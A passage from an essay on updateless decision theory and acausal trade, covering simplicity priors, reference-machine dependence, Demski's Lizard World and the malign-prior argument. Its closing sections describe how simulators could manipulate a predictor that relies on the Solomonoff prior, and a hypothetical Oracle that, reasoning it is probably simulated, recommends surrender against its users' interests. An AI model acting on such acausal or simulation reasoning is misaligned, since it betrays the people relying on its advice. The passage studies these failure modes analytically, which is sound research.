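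The drawback is that nobody knows the laws of physics before making observations, so an agent with this prior has in effect updated on physics and then stopped. Stopping there may be sensible, but it needs a justification that the updateless rule doesn't provide. A critic can ask why the agent may exclude partners because experiments have refuted their laws of physics, but not because it has seen how a coin landed.

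| Prior | Partners it admits | Partners it excludes | Partners it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length over worlds | Inhabitants of any computable world | Inhabitants of uncomputable worlds | Those in worlds with short programs, however slow |
| Solomonoff's prior | Observers with any finite stream of data | Observers whose endless streams no program can print | Observers who are easy to locate in simple worlds |
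| Speed prior | Inhabitants of worlds that a program can compute step by step | Inhabitants of worlds with endless true randomness | Those in worlds with short, fast programs |
| Our physics only | Inhabitants of other histories under our laws | Anyone living under other laws | Those in histories that our laws make probable |

### Worlds that no program can produce

Three of these priors give no weight to a world that a computer can't produce. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, tests this with a story about aliens who offer to sell Earth black boxes that can determine, once an hour, whether a given program will ever halt. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, so such a box, called a halting oracle, would show that the laws of physics are not computable. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault. But the AI that protects Earth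 from fraud uses a universal prior, so it gives the aliens' claim zero probability. It attributes the sample's record to luck and forbids the sale.

Most people would eventually believe the aliens, but an agent that gives them zero weight never can, because conditioning multiplies weights and any multiple of zero is zero. Dai considers basing the prior on a more powerful machine with its own oracle, but this prior gives zero weight to boxes that answer halting questions about that machine. He had also proposed measuring complexity by the shortest description in the language of set theory. This admits far more worlds, but it still gives zero weight to a device that can decide the truth of any statement in set theory.

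Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, defended the universal prior in Dai's 2009 thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. Since human reasoning about uncomputable things is presumably computable, he argued, someone using the prior could learn to predict anything about the box that a person could.

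This is a good defence of using the prior for prediction. It is a weaker defence of using it for trade, because an agent that predicts the box's answers well may still give no weight to a world in which a true oracle exists. An agent that gives that world no weight has no reason to trade with its inhabitants.

This exclusion still leaves room for people who appear to have a halting oracle. Schmidhuber cites mathematician Gregory Chaitin's result about a number called the halting probability, whose first n bits are enough to decide which statements are provable in any system describable in slightly fewer than n bits. Similarly, about 1,000 bits are enough to determine whether each program of up to 1,000 bits halts. A computable world can therefore contain a box that gives all of these answers correctly, which adds about 1,000 bits to the world's description. People who never ask about longer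 programs couldn't tell the box from a real oracle. Under a prior based on description length, these people are possible partners, with a weight of about 2^(−1,000) relative to the same world without the box. A speed prior gives them almost no weight, because extracting the answers takes an astronomical amount of time.

### A universal prior over values

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong considers and rejects the pre-existence deal, which applies the same idea to what agents want. The deal uses a universal prior over possible values, so it would strongly favour simple ones.

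Suppose one value takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 50. If each extra bit halves a value's weight, the simple value counts 2^30, or about a billion, times as much. Under the waiting-souls rule, an agent with the complicated value should then give up as much as a billion units of it for one unit of the simple value. An agent with the simple value would do almost nothing in return. Human values probably take a long program to describe, so a human who joined such a deal might end up working for whatever simple aims are easiest to promote, such as making green objects.

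Two things weaken this result. First, complicated values often have simple parts, and agents with very different values may share one, such as wanting more living things. They can pool their weight behind that part. Second, values can be less complicated than they look. Suppose a creature evolved in a world that takes 400 bits to describe, and locating the creature in that world takes another 111. We can specify its values by describing the world, pointing to the creature, and adding a fixed program that reads off what it wants. Its values then take at most 511 bits plus the length of that program, even if writing them out would take many pages.

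Other agents can't always help promote a value, even if it has a short description. Armstrong's example is a value that counts the nodes in a network in which every node knows the name of every other. This is easy to state, but an agent elsewhere can't add a node that the rest know by name. A simplicity prior over values would give this aim a large weight, even though no distant or merely possible partner could advance it. Simplicity still helps in most cases, and Armstrong expects simple preferences to be easier for strangers to work out and more likely to come up even when agents have different priors.

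### Unusual agents

Agents with rare values or rare ways of deciding may find few partners. Armstrong argues that partners who can't interact with such an agent can't learn that it is unusual, so they can't adjust their behaviour to suit it. The agent's own existence may be evidence that its type is common, but only agents of the same type can use that evidence, so they may be the only ones willing to trade with it. If every agent is unusual enough and wants something distinct enough, there may be no acausal trade at all, though Armstrong allows that there could be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

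Two updateless agents with a shared prior would at least agree on how rare each of them is. In the simple model, a rare partner can still get a deal but gains very little from it. Working out what a partner wants uses resources, and if those are worth more than the small gain, the result is the one Armstrong describes.

Armstrong also argues that unusual agents have less reason to cooperate. Suppose a million humans all want the same thing, and one of them will control humanity's resources. The person who gets control happens to decide in a way unconnected to how the others would decide. Distant partners only know what humans are like in general, so this person's choice changes how they treat humanity by about one part in a million. Armstrong thinks it can be rational for such a person to take what the partners provide and give nothing back.

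This reasoning works for an updateful agent but fails for an updateless one. If the human side of the deal gives up 1 unit and gains 3, someone who has learned that they are in control saves 1 unit by defecting and loses 0.000003. An updateless agent compares policies before it knows who will be in control. A policy of defecting has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1 unit, which is worth 0.000001, and loses 0.000003 whoever is chosen, so the agent keeps the deal. Being unusual reduces both the expected saving and the loss, but the loss remains larger.

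### Does the case for simplicity carry over?

The main argument for simplicity priors is that nobody can learn from experience without something like them. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes a law under which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On 31 May, that law fits the evidence as well as the ordinary one. A simplicity prior favours the ordinary law because a program with a special clause for one date is longer. Matolcsi thinks this matches intuition well, but doubts that such a prior can define probability, partly because it depends on the reference machine and because agents could exploit it.

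Arithmetic also gives a weaker argument for favouring short programs. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many below any given length, so weights that add up to 1 must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. Every prior over programs therefore favours short ones in the long run, but it can still give a 500-bit world more weight than a 400-bit one.

The exact weights in a prior matter little for prediction, because evidence corrects them. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using their speed prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a sequence generated by a reasonably fast deterministic program, and they prove a similar bound for Schmidhuber's speed prior. Yet these two priors give opposite terms in the deal between X and Y. Predictors soon stop caring how much weight they first gave to worlds that the data have ruled out, but updateless traders continue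 to care because their merely possible partners live in those worlds.

A small example separates what learning requires from what trade requires. An agent first sees a red or a green light, and after that its world is either regular or irregular. Here are two priors it might have:

| | Red, regular | Red, irregular | Green, regular | Green, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
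| Prior 2 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

After seeing either light, the agent expects a regular world with probability 0.8 under both priors, so it learns equally well with either. But if it sees red and considers a deal with partners in the green worlds, Prior 1 gives the red and green worlds equal weight, while Prior 2 favours the red worlds by 9 to 1. The need to learn from experience is a reason to favour regular worlds over irregular ones that begin the same way, but it doesn't limit the odds between worlds that differ from the first observation, as X and Y may well do.

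The case for simplicity priors does bear on worlds that share a history and separate later. A prior that learns well from a long run of fair coin tosses must give heads and tails nearly equal weight on the next toss, so the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails would trade on nearly equal terms. The case is therefore much stronger for the partner in a counterfactual mugging than for a partner who lives under alien laws.

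Hutter's derivation of the preference for simplicity is another way to defend it. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that an observer is equally likely to be in the output of any program up to some very large length L. If the shortest program for a universe has l bits, adding useless bits to the end gives about 2^(L−l) programs with the same output, and it is a theorem that there are not many more. Simple universes therefore appear more often, in proportion to 2^(−l), even though all programs are weighted equally.

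On this view, an agent has reason to do more for partners in simple worlds because there are more copies of them to benefit. But these partners all exist, even if they are distant, so an updateful agent could trade with them too. If only one world exists, there are no copies to count, and the derivation gives no reason to favour one merely possible partner over another.

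## The choice of programming language behind a universal prior

The description length of a world depends on the programming language. One language may have a short command for something that takes many commands in another, so the same world can take 500 bits to describe in the first and 700 in the second. There are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own universal prior. An agent that uses a universal prior therefore has to pick a reference machine, and its choice can change which merely possible partners it helps.

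### How far two machines can disagree

Suppose U and V are universal machines. U can run any program written for V if it first reads a translator, a program that makes U behave like V. The invariance theorem uses this fact to limit how much the two machines can disagree. In the form given by Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, it reads

K_U(w) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(w),

where K_U(w) is the description length of w on U, and K_U(V) is the length of the shortest translator that makes U imitate V. The proof is short. The translator followed by V's shortest program for w is a program for w on U, so U's shortest program for w can't be longer than the two together. The same holds with U and V swapped. Since neither translator depends on w, the description lengths on the two machines never differ by more than a constant, however complicated the world is.

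A trade depends on the odds between two worlds, which can change by a larger factor than either world's weight. Let a be the length of the translator from V to U, and b the length of the translator from U to V. Switching from V to U can lengthen one world's description by up to a bits and shorten the other's by up to b bits. The odds can therefore change by a factor of up to 2^(a + b). If each translator takes 100 bits, that factor is 2^200.

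A far smaller change can reverse a decision. Suppose the actual world takes 500 bits to specify on each of two machines, while a partner's world takes 505 bits on the first and 520 on the second. If the agent's policy is to give up 1 unit in the actual world, the partner makes something in its own world that is worth 1,000 units to the agent.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the actual world | 500 bits | 500 bits |
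| Length of the partner's world | 505 bits | 520 bits |
| Weight of the partner's world relative to the actual one | 1/32 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Weighted return on 1 unit | 31.25 | 0.00095 |
| Updateless agent's decision | Accept | Refuse |

Two agents could have the same values and evidence, and agree that the partner doesn't exist, yet only one of them would trade with it. They differ by 15 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary computer text.

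The choice between these machines matters only when the partner offers between 32 and about a million units. If it offered 20 units, both agents would refuse, and if it offered 2 million, both would accept.

The partner also has to choose a machine. Suppose the agent in the actual world uses the second machine and the partner uses the first. The agent gives its own world odds of 2^20 to 1, while the partner gives the agent's world odds of only 2^5 to 1. By the condition for agents with different priors, they can trade only if a gift is worth more than about 181 times what the giver gives up. Such mismatches may be common, because a language that seems natural to an agent's designers probably has short commands for things in their own world, which would lead each agent to give its own world more weight.

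Müller gives an extreme example of machine dependence. A string s of a million random coin tosses almost certainly has no short program on a natural machine, so that machine gives s a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its input is 0, and passes the rest of its input to the natural machine when the first bit is 1. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a weight of more than 1/2.

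Suppose s describes a partner's world, and the actual world takes 500 bits to describe on the natural machine. The actual world is then about 2^999,500 times as likely as the partner's. On the second machine, the actual world takes 501 bits and the partner's takes 1, so the partner's world is 2^500 times as likely. An updateless agent that used this machine would give up nearly everything for that partner, provided each could serve the other's values. Switching machines changes the odds between the two worlds by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, almost as much as the theorem allows. The odds among all the other worlds stay the same, because each world's shortest program gets exactly one bit longer.

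Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that how reassuring the constant is depends on whether the machines or the string are fixed first. For two fixed machines, the difference in description length becomes negligible as a share of the total as strings get longer. But if the string is fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. Trade resembles the second case, because the two worlds are given and the machine is still to be chosen. *Law without law* follows the field's usual practice of citing the theorem and then fixing an arbitrary universal machine. That is fine for results that hold up to a constant, but the terms of a deal are not among them.

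### Why evidence doesn't settle it

The standard answer to this problem among people who use universal priors for prediction is that disagreements between predictors based on different languages fade as data accumulate. Neth (2022) calls this the convergence reply in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* and illustrates such a disagreement with a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones in an ordinary language, but longer in a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, so predictors based on the two languages can disagree about the eleventh digit.

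*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) presents the result behind it. If the data come from a random process with computable probabilities, a predictor's total expected error over all its predictions has a fixed upper limit. The limit depends on how easily the predictor's machine can imitate the process. With a limit of 300 bits, for example, the expected error over the first million predictions averages at most 0.0003 bits per prediction. Predictors on different machines all approach the true probabilities, so their predictions converge.

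This reply fails for many merely possible partners. Neth and Sterkenburg are concerned with prediction, so the argument for this is an inference from the updateless rule. If each world fixes everything an agent in it will see, conditioning can change the odds between two worlds only by ruling one of them out. Predictors on different machines therefore come to agree because the evidence eliminates the worlds they disagreed about, but an updateless agent keeps those worlds at their prior weights.

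In the example with 505 and 520 bits, an updateful agent refuses the deal on either machine once it has seen something that happens only in its own world. An updateless agent still uses a ratio of 1/32 or about one in a million, depending on its machine, and further evidence would not bring these ratios closer together.

Partners who share a long past with the agent are an exception, as in a counterfactual mugging that follows many fair coin tosses. Let x be everything that happened before the toss, and let M be a universal prior over histories. The prior odds between histories that continue with heads and histories that continue with tails are

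M(x, then heads) / M(x, then tails).

A predictor would give these same odds on the toss after seeing x. So if a long past makes predictors on two machines agree about the toss, updateless agents on those machines also agree without having updated.

Even a long shared past doesn't guarantee that two of these predictors will agree. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter notes that for any two of them, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. Neth raises a more practical difficulty. No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly, so a real agent has to use a computable approximation, and approximations based on different machines don't always converge. Neth presents this as a dilemma, because insisting on convergence requires priors that no one can use, while using approximations gives up the guarantee.

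Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to a universal prior, given a suitable choice of machine and of limits on the calculation. So if we know that an agent approximates a universal prior, we can't infer anything about which partners it favours unless we also know the machine and the limits.

### The search for a natural machine

It is hard to state a rule that disqualifies machines like the one with a million coin tosses built in, even though most people would agree that such a machine is unnatural.

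Müller tried to find one. He noticed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The rigged-up machine imitates the natural one after reading a single bit, but the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged-up one. He therefore proposed weighting machines by how often other machines end up imitating them.

The method is a random walk that visits only universal machines. It can start at any of them. The machine receives a random bit, and the way it treats the rest of its input makes it, in effect, a new machine. That machine receives another random bit, and so on. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, those shares could serve as the machines' weights. Averaging all the universal priors with these weights would give a single prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

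Müller proved that the walk never settles down in this way. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines in which the walk passes from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least that chance of following the series forever, and therefore no fixed shares exist. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

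The method does work for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one particular universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine. Müller also shows that no set can be uniquely natural. If you relabel the outputs of any working set by a computable rule, so that the string that stood for one world now stands for another, the new set works just as well and the weights move with the labels.

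Relabelling reflects a real choice, because someone always has to decide how to write a world down as a string. In Müller's example, a record of a box of gas could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. A relabelling could swap the strings that represent the actual world and the partner's world, and so swap the weights an updateless agent gives them.

Müller's proof shows why an updateless agent can't get a prior by treating all programming languages equally. Doing so would mean including every relabelled version of every machine, which would give each world the same weight as infinitely many others. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, they would all have to be zero.

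Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. He proves this only for his own method and bases the broader claim on the argument about relabelling. Someone could resist the broader claim by showing that one way of encoding worlds is right, but they would need a reason from outside the theory of computation, which treats all these encodings alike. Sterkenburg sees no principled way to pick out a most natural machine. He also reports that Solomonoff long regarded the dependence as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. In his later writings, Solomonoff accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective piece of prior information.

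Sterkenburg's 2016 paper draws on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that explains why the search is so difficult. The theorem concerns the computable ways of giving some weight to every random process whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Every universal machine corresponds to one of these weightings, and every such weighting corresponds to a machine, so choosing a machine is just another way of choosing a prior. In 2026, Sterkenburg wrote that arguments for a preferred machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what the data will be like.

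For an updateless agent, an argument for a particular programming language is also an argument about how much weight each possible trading partner should get. It may still be reasonable to exclude languages with whole worlds built into them. This would remove the most extreme deals, but it wouldn't settle the terms of ordinary ones, because the length of a partner's shortest description can easily differ by 15 bits between two sensible languages.

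### Is the arbitrariness objectionable?

Arbitrary weights are a problem if they are supposed to match some fact and nothing supports one choice over another. They are less of a problem if they express what the agent wants, because nobody expects an agent to prove that its basic wants are correct.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai finds the same difficulty in every answer he considers to this question. A prior should represent total ignorance, yet anyone can read some information off it. In a universal prior, that information includes the choice of machine, and Dai asks where it came from. One possible answer is that evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai responds that if evolution works like learning from experience, it too must have started from a prior, which should have represented total ignorance.

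He considers four readings of the weights. The last column of the table applies each of them to the deal in the 505/520 example.

| What the weights measure | Dai's difficulty | Is the deal objectionably arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each world is to be the only real one | Nothing indicates how one world came to be real | Yes |
| How likely the agent is to be in each world, if all are real | There is no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal | Yes |
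| How real each world is | Nothing indicates why some worlds are more real | Yes |
| How much the agent cares about each world, if all are real | The agent could have cared differently | No, if the weights match what it cares about |

On the first three readings, the two agents in the example disagree about a fact, and neither has a good reason for its answer. If one gives up a unit and the other doesn't, the difference comes from an unsupported belief. On the fourth reading, they differ only in how much they care about the partner's world. One cares about it 1/32 as much as about its own, and the other cares roughly a millionth as much.

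Dai leans towards the fourth reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best. He also thinks it fits well with updateless decision theory, under which ordinary updating is only an approximation that works in most situations. He concedes that it might add another hard problem to those people already have about values.

A commenter on the post objected that if the weights reflect how much people care about each world, people might as well care only about worlds where everything turns out the way they want. The reply was that people don't. Even if someone proved that all possible worlds are real, most people still wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple worlds.

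This is a fair answer to the worry about wishful thinking, but it doesn't settle the terms of trade. Refusing to buy lottery tickets shows something about how a person weighs worlds much like this one, though not whether they care about a world with alien laws 1/32 as much as about their own or a millionth as much. Most people probably have no settled view on that.

Another objection is that a weight can be subjective without being a value. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they accept certain standards of reasoning, and it seems odd to say that they just care more about worlds with sunrises. The objection is strongest for worlds that share our past, where the standards of ordinary prediction apply. Those standards offer little guidance on worlds that were different from the start, so it is easier to treat the weights given to trading partners in them as a matter of caring.

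The fourth reading also defends only the weights that an agent would have had anyway. If a designer picks a reference machine for convenience, the resulting weights may not match what anyone cares about, and the deals are then objectionably arbitrary even on this reading. (A designer who picks the machine deliberately could use it to steer the deals.)

One suggestion in the same discussion is that choosing the weights should become a job for moral philosophy, as choosing utility functions already is. Dai has held in later comments that philosophers may still find out what priors should be. If they do, at least one of the two agents in the example is making a mistake, even though its weights express what it cares about.

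Matolcsi is more pessimistic about formal priors. He describes a convoluted machine on which a very short program encodes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. He rejects the convergence reply because he has to decide now whether to go next door, and he doesn't have unlimited evidence. He thinks the problem of choosing a machine affects every formal prior he can think of. The prior that admits only histories under our own laws may be an exception, because the laws supply the odds between histories, but that prior depends on observation.

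Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain. For stranger questions, he prefers to ask which action leads to a better world by his own values, all things considered. On his view, then, a deal that depends on the choice of machine is objectionably arbitrary if the agent makes it only because some formal prior recommends it.

An agent that gives up probabilities still needs weights. Matolcsi himself says he needs some way to compare the effects of his actions across infinitely many possible worlds. Any method for deciding whether to give up 1 unit here for 1,000 units in a partner's world implies a minimum weight for that world, and the agent still needs a reason for choosing that minimum.

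## When unlikely worlds in a broad prior take over the agent's decisions

A possible world's influence on an updateless agent depends on the world's weight in the prior multiplied by how much it can offer. An agent that sets no minimum weight can therefore end up basing its decisions on a world it considers almost impossible, if enough is at stake there. This can happen because some possible world happens to reward odd behaviour, or because possible agents know the prior and choose their offers to exploit it.

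### Lizard World

The simplest example of the accidental kind comes from Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. An agent's prior gives it a 50% chance each of being on Earth or in Lizard World. On Earth, Omega offers the usual counterfactual mugging. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would. An updateful agent refuses Omega, so the lizards reward a policy of refusing.

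An agent that finds itself on Earth knows that it isn't in Lizard World, but it still compares policies by its prior. Let q be the weight of Lizard World and R the reward there. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average if the agent is on Earth, so it is worth 4,950(1 − q) overall. A policy of refusing is worth qR. The agent refuses when

qR > 4,950(1 − q).

If q is 1/2, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If q is one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $4.95 billion.

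The lizards' reward is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging, so a strictly updateful agent would ignore it. Demski therefore has the lizards make an exception for this one incentive.

The standard answer to the counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the choice. Demski considers this a large assumption. A realistic agent has to learn that it is facing a mugging, and it can't learn much without a broad prior, which gives some weight to many strange worlds. He expects an updateless agent with such a prior to obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

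If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the lizards can sway the agent however small their weight is, as long as it is above zero. They have to double the reward for each extra bit in the description of their world. But a short program can specify an enormous number, so a few extra bits can raise the reward far more than the lizards need. A limit on utility removes this problem. If no outcome is worth more than $1 billion to the agent, lizards with a weight of one in a million can offer at most $1,000 in expectation, and the agent pays Omega.

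In the comments on his essay, Demski considers the case where the lizards reward refusals in many worlds, so that the description of their world doesn't have to single out Earth. If utility has a limit, this spreads the reward thinly. He suggests the lizards might avoid this by rewarding only agents who refuse every mugging everywhere. It isn't clear that this helps them much, because an updateless agent would compare that one reward with everything it stood to gain from all the muggings together.

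### Do opposite worlds cancel out?

One reader objected that for every Lizard World there may be an anti-Lizard World that rewards paying. Such worlds affect the agent only if one kind outweighs the other, so the problem may be much less common than the essay implies. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still thinks it unlikely that all these worlds cancel out. He expects that in many situations they will influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does, unless someone designs the prior with this problem in mind.

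When the rewards are large, the lizards and anti-lizards cancel out only if their weights are very close. Suppose both offer $1 trillion. The agent refuses Omega if the lizards' weight exceeds the anti-lizards' by more than about five in a billion. If the lizards' world has a weight of 2^(−20) and the anti-lizards' world takes one more bit to describe, the difference is about one in two million, nearly a hundred times that threshold.

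Cancellation is also less plausible when the inhabitants of possible worlds have reasons for what they reward, because many may share those reasons.

### Do ordinary Bayesians have the same problem?

Wei Dai asked whether this problem is special to updateless agents. An updateful agent might give a high probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and that this would solve the problem with the lizards too.

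Demski replied that updateless agents are worse off because they can't use updateful agents' remedies. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange god as evidence comes in. A simplicity prior should either make it favour such gods only when the evidence is good or penalise them for their long descriptions. People can also correct the agent by giving it feedback on how good its options are. For an updateless agent, only the prior weight counts, so evidence and feedback don't reduce the lizards' influence. Demski also doubts that a preference for simplicity would do much to exclude their world.

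Dai's god is a hard case for any agent, because the god does nothing until people die, so observations before then would be the same if there were no god. The two kinds of agent differ most clearly in how they treat worlds that the evidence rules out, such as Lizard World.

Someone who trusts the prior can deny that any of this is a problem. In a dialogue in the essay, an imaginary critic tells Demski that an updateless agent gives up what is best on Earth only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior isn't always a good one. When people set up a thought experiment, they stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly, but nobody can stipulate this for a real agent. The critic has a point if the weights express how much the agent cares about each world, since an agent that cares about Lizard World is right to refuse Omega. The critic's defence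 is much weaker if Lizard World has its weight only because the agent needed a broad prior in order to learn. (Demski's own solution lets the agent revise its prior as it learns.)

### Nosy neighbours

A similar problem arises when an agent is unsure what is valuable. In an example Demski discusses with a reader, the agent gives equal weight to two worlds. In puppy world, puppies are what matters, and the agent can make puppies worth 90 units. In rainbow world, rainbows are what matters, and the agent can make rainbows worth 100 units because they are easier to produce. The agent learns which world it is in before it makes anything.

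| Policy | Value if each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Value if each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in puppy world, rainbows in rainbow world | 95 | 95 |
| Rainbows in puppy world, puppies in rainbow world | 0 | 95 |

If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world, the agent does best to find out which world it is in and make what matters there. Demski calls hypotheses that also assign value to what happens in other worlds "nosy neighbours". If the rainbow hypothesis is one of these, it counts rainbows made in puppy world as much as those made in rainbow world, so always making rainbows is worth half of 200. An updateless agent then makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters.

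Changing the weights doesn't make learning useful again. If rainbow world has weight p, always making rainbows is worth 200p and always making puppies is worth 180(1 − p). Making what matters in each world is worth 100p + 90(1 − p), which is the average of the two, so it never beats both. The agent makes rainbows everywhere if p is above 9/19 (about 0.47) and puppies everywhere if p is below that.

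Slightly nosy hypotheses can have the same effect if the prior is lopsided enough. Suppose that under each hypothesis, things in the other world are worth a tenth of what they would be worth in its own. With equal weights, making what matters in each world still scores higher than making rainbows in both, by 95 to 55. But if the rainbow hypothesis has a weight above 0.9, the agent makes rainbows in both worlds.

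The reader doubted that such hypotheses make sense, because it seems odd to say that puppies matter even in the world where rainbows are what matters. Demski answers that every world contains mathematical facts, some of which describe what happens in other possible worlds. A utility function that counts the puppies in arbitrary computations therefore counts puppies in those worlds too. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on nosy neighbours making sense, since part of his point is that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense.

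Trade with merely possible partners depends on the same sort of nosiness, so a rule that excluded all nosy hypotheses would also prevent these trades.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT*, a later post, thinks that always making rainbows is correct here. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. A reply in the thread accepts this if the equal weights describe a mixture of things that people want, but not if they describe uncertainty about people's true values, because then the best outcome is to promote the true ones. The commenter wondered whether nosiness removes this distinction. For an updateless agent it does, because finding out which values are true doesn't change the weight it gives the others.

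### Agents who exploit a known prior

The lizards reward refusal because they happen to like it. Agents with more practical aims could get more by working out which prior someone uses and acting accordingly. The best-known argument about this concerns prediction rather than trade. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside the worlds it covers could manipulate whoever relies on it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument, which runs as follows:

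1. Someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a stream of data, such as what a particular person types next.
2. One program that fits the data computes our whole universe and picks out the typing. Another computes a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and picks out the typing in their simulation. If the other universe is simple enough, the second program may be the shorter one, and so count for more.
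3. The inhabitants of that universe realise that it is simple, and that short programs read their output from places in it that are easy to describe. They take control of those places.
4. They look for worlds in which somebody uses the prior to make an important decision. They simulate these worlds and output the correct data until the decision comes.
5. They then output whatever will lead the person to decide as they wish.

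Xu argues that a program that is accurate at first and misleading later need not be longer than one that is always accurate, because the switch doesn't have to be written into the program. The program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a place to read the output, and the universe's inhabitants decide when to mislead.

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. He allows up to 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the place to read, about 16 bytes in all, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Hutter's lowest guess for our own laws of physics was 2,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the least certain part of Xu's estimate, because nobody knows whether intelligent life could grow from a pattern that fits in a 64-cell square.

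The would-be manipulators can also choose their targets, ignoring everyone whose reference machine makes the manipulators' universe complicated. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would increase the manipulators' influence over them by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of description length. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes how they could pick the cases. They would sample civilisations that use the prior, then weight each one by how probable its version of the prior makes the manipulators' universe and by how much they would gain from corrupting its predictions.

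The cancellation objection applies here too, since agents in different universes will want different things. Xu answers that weights fall exponentially with length, so a single simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, their agents could agree that each universe's group would intervene with a probability of 1%. Each group would then get about a hundredth of the resources in expectation, instead of the groups cancelling each other out.

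### The manipulated Oracle

Matolcsi (2024) says in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior. In his story, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. People ask it whether their president, looking back in ten years, would be more likely to approve of going to war with some neighbouring aliens or of giving in to their demands. By any normal calculation, the president would be more likely to approve of going to war.

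But the Oracle reasons that advanced civilisations could easily simulate an Oracle at a moment like this, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence real Oracles. It also estimates that more civilisations share the aliens' values than share human ones. It infers that the simulators probably show an approving president to Oracles that recommend surrender, so it recommends surrender.

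Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities when expected value is what matters. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but a decision in the real world matters a billion times as much. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real case still counts a thousand times as much as all the simulations together. A decision-maker that weighs the stakes would therefore act as though it were in the real world.

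There is an exception if the simulators control a huge universe and reward simulated agents with resources there. These simulators are making the agent an offer as well as distorting a prediction. As in acausal trade, the offer's value depends on the simulators' weight in the prior and on their resources.

### From simulations to offers

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) uses the name Predictoria for the world where someone relies on the prior, and Adversaria for the world whose inhabitants try to influence that prior. In the discussion of his post, one participant claimed that Adversaria can exploit both updateful and updateless agents. Adversaria can run so many simulations of an updateful agent that the agent gives them too much probability and believes it is probably in one. It can then reward the simulated agents for doing what Adversaria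 wants. Adversaria can simply offer an updateless agent an acausal trade, which the agent values too highly.

The simulations have to reproduce everything the updateful agent has seen, or it will rule them out. An updateless agent doesn't need to think it might be in a simulation, so the offer can come from a world that looks nothing like its own, as long as someone there can predict its policy.

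The same participant argued that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude exposes an agent to very bad deals. The condition for traders with different priors shows how bad they could be. Suppose a partner gives both worlds equal weight, the agent gives the partner's world a thousand times the weight of its own, and each gift is worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver. The agent will then give up a unit for anything over 1/3,000 of a unit from the partner. With the partner's prior, it would have required more than 1/3 of a unit, a thousand times as much. Accepting the lower amount is a bad deal if the partner's prior is the right one.

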